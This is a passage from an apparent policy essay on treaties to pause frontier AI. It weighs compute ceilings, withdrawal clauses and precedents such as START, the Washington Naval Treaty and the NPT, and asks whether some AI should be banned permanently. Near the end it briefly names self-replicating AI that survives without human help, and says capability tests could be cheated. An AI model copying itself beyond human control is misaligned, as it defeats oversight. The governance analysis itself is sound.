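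This is a realistic compromise, because states could sign without agreeing on what safe AI would look like. But it favors any government that wants the limits to end, which would only need to reject the proposals and then refuse an extension. A fixed ceiling would also become much less effective over five years. At k = 3, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, about half of what Grok 4 used. At k = 10, it would match one that takes 10²⁹. The parties would still need to restrict research or keep lowering the ceiling in the meantime.

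### Leaving early

Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke would allow this on four months' notice. A country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to overtake the members, and Finke wants members to be free to resume development before that country could finish a frontier data centre. The fastest one so far took about four months to build. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

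During the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period, a departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. This deliberately makes leaving almost pointless, but it may also put governments off joining. Finke's shorter period is more attractive to them but gives the remaining members less protection. It also seems to assume a high compute ceiling. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days takes only about 320 H100s, which an outsider could install much faster than a whole data centre, so under the MIRI ceiling the same reasoning would call for even less notice. Advance warning is most valuable late in a pause, because in Gan's model a breakout then leaves the other side less time to respond.

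Earlier treaties show several ways such agreements can end. The 1991 START treaty had a 15-year term, could be extended by five years, and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it. The last treaty in the series, New START, received its one permitted five-year extension, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, and the treaty has now expired.

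The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end the whole agreement after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Several parties broke the treaty's terms or spirit, and then Japan gave notice. Finke still counts the treaty as a relative success. It restrained battleship construction for over a decade, but it failed when one naval power decided it would do better without limits.

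North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Many members have never recognised the second withdrawal as valid, but this had little effect on North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A notice period gives the other parties time to respond, but it helps only if they are willing to act.

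An AI agreement could usefully borrow a clause from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, because states would be most tempted to abandon limits on AI during a war. Under that clause, a state that has given notice of withdrawal but is at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the war ends. However, no nuclear power has joined the treaty, so none has accepted the clause.

### Should some AI never be built?

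Finke reports that Aguirre, whose plan would keep AI as a tool, has argued that people should never develop AI beyond certain levels. On that view, an exit clause is a mistake because no later development would justify lifting the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention likewise sets no date or achievement after which states may make biological weapons.

A permanent ban, if companies expect it to last, gives them more reason than a pause to move to other work. Companies that expect the limits to end have an incentive to keep their teams together, stockpile ideas and lobby for an early finish. A permanent ban would also avoid the argument over when AI has become safe enough, in which the companies with the most to gain would supply much of the evidence.

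A mistake under this option would be hard to correct. If researchers did find a reliable way to control superintelligence, people would still go without whatever it could do to improve medicine or reduce poverty. Finke also rates the option low on the freedom it leaves to states, and expects states with too little freedom to be more likely to break an agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that says nothing about leaving, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The parties can still end the treaty at any time if they all consent.

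Finke suggests that a permanent limit would make more sense if it applied to dangerous abilities, such as the ability of a system to copy itself and survive without human help. Such a rule wouldn't need loosening as safety research advanced, because it would never have covered harmless systems. Nobody yet has a test for those abilities that a determined developer couldn't cheat, so for now a permanent ban would also have to rely on counting operations. Algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 8 per cent a year for the 10²⁵ FLOP system to remain impossible to train on 16 H100s for 50 years.
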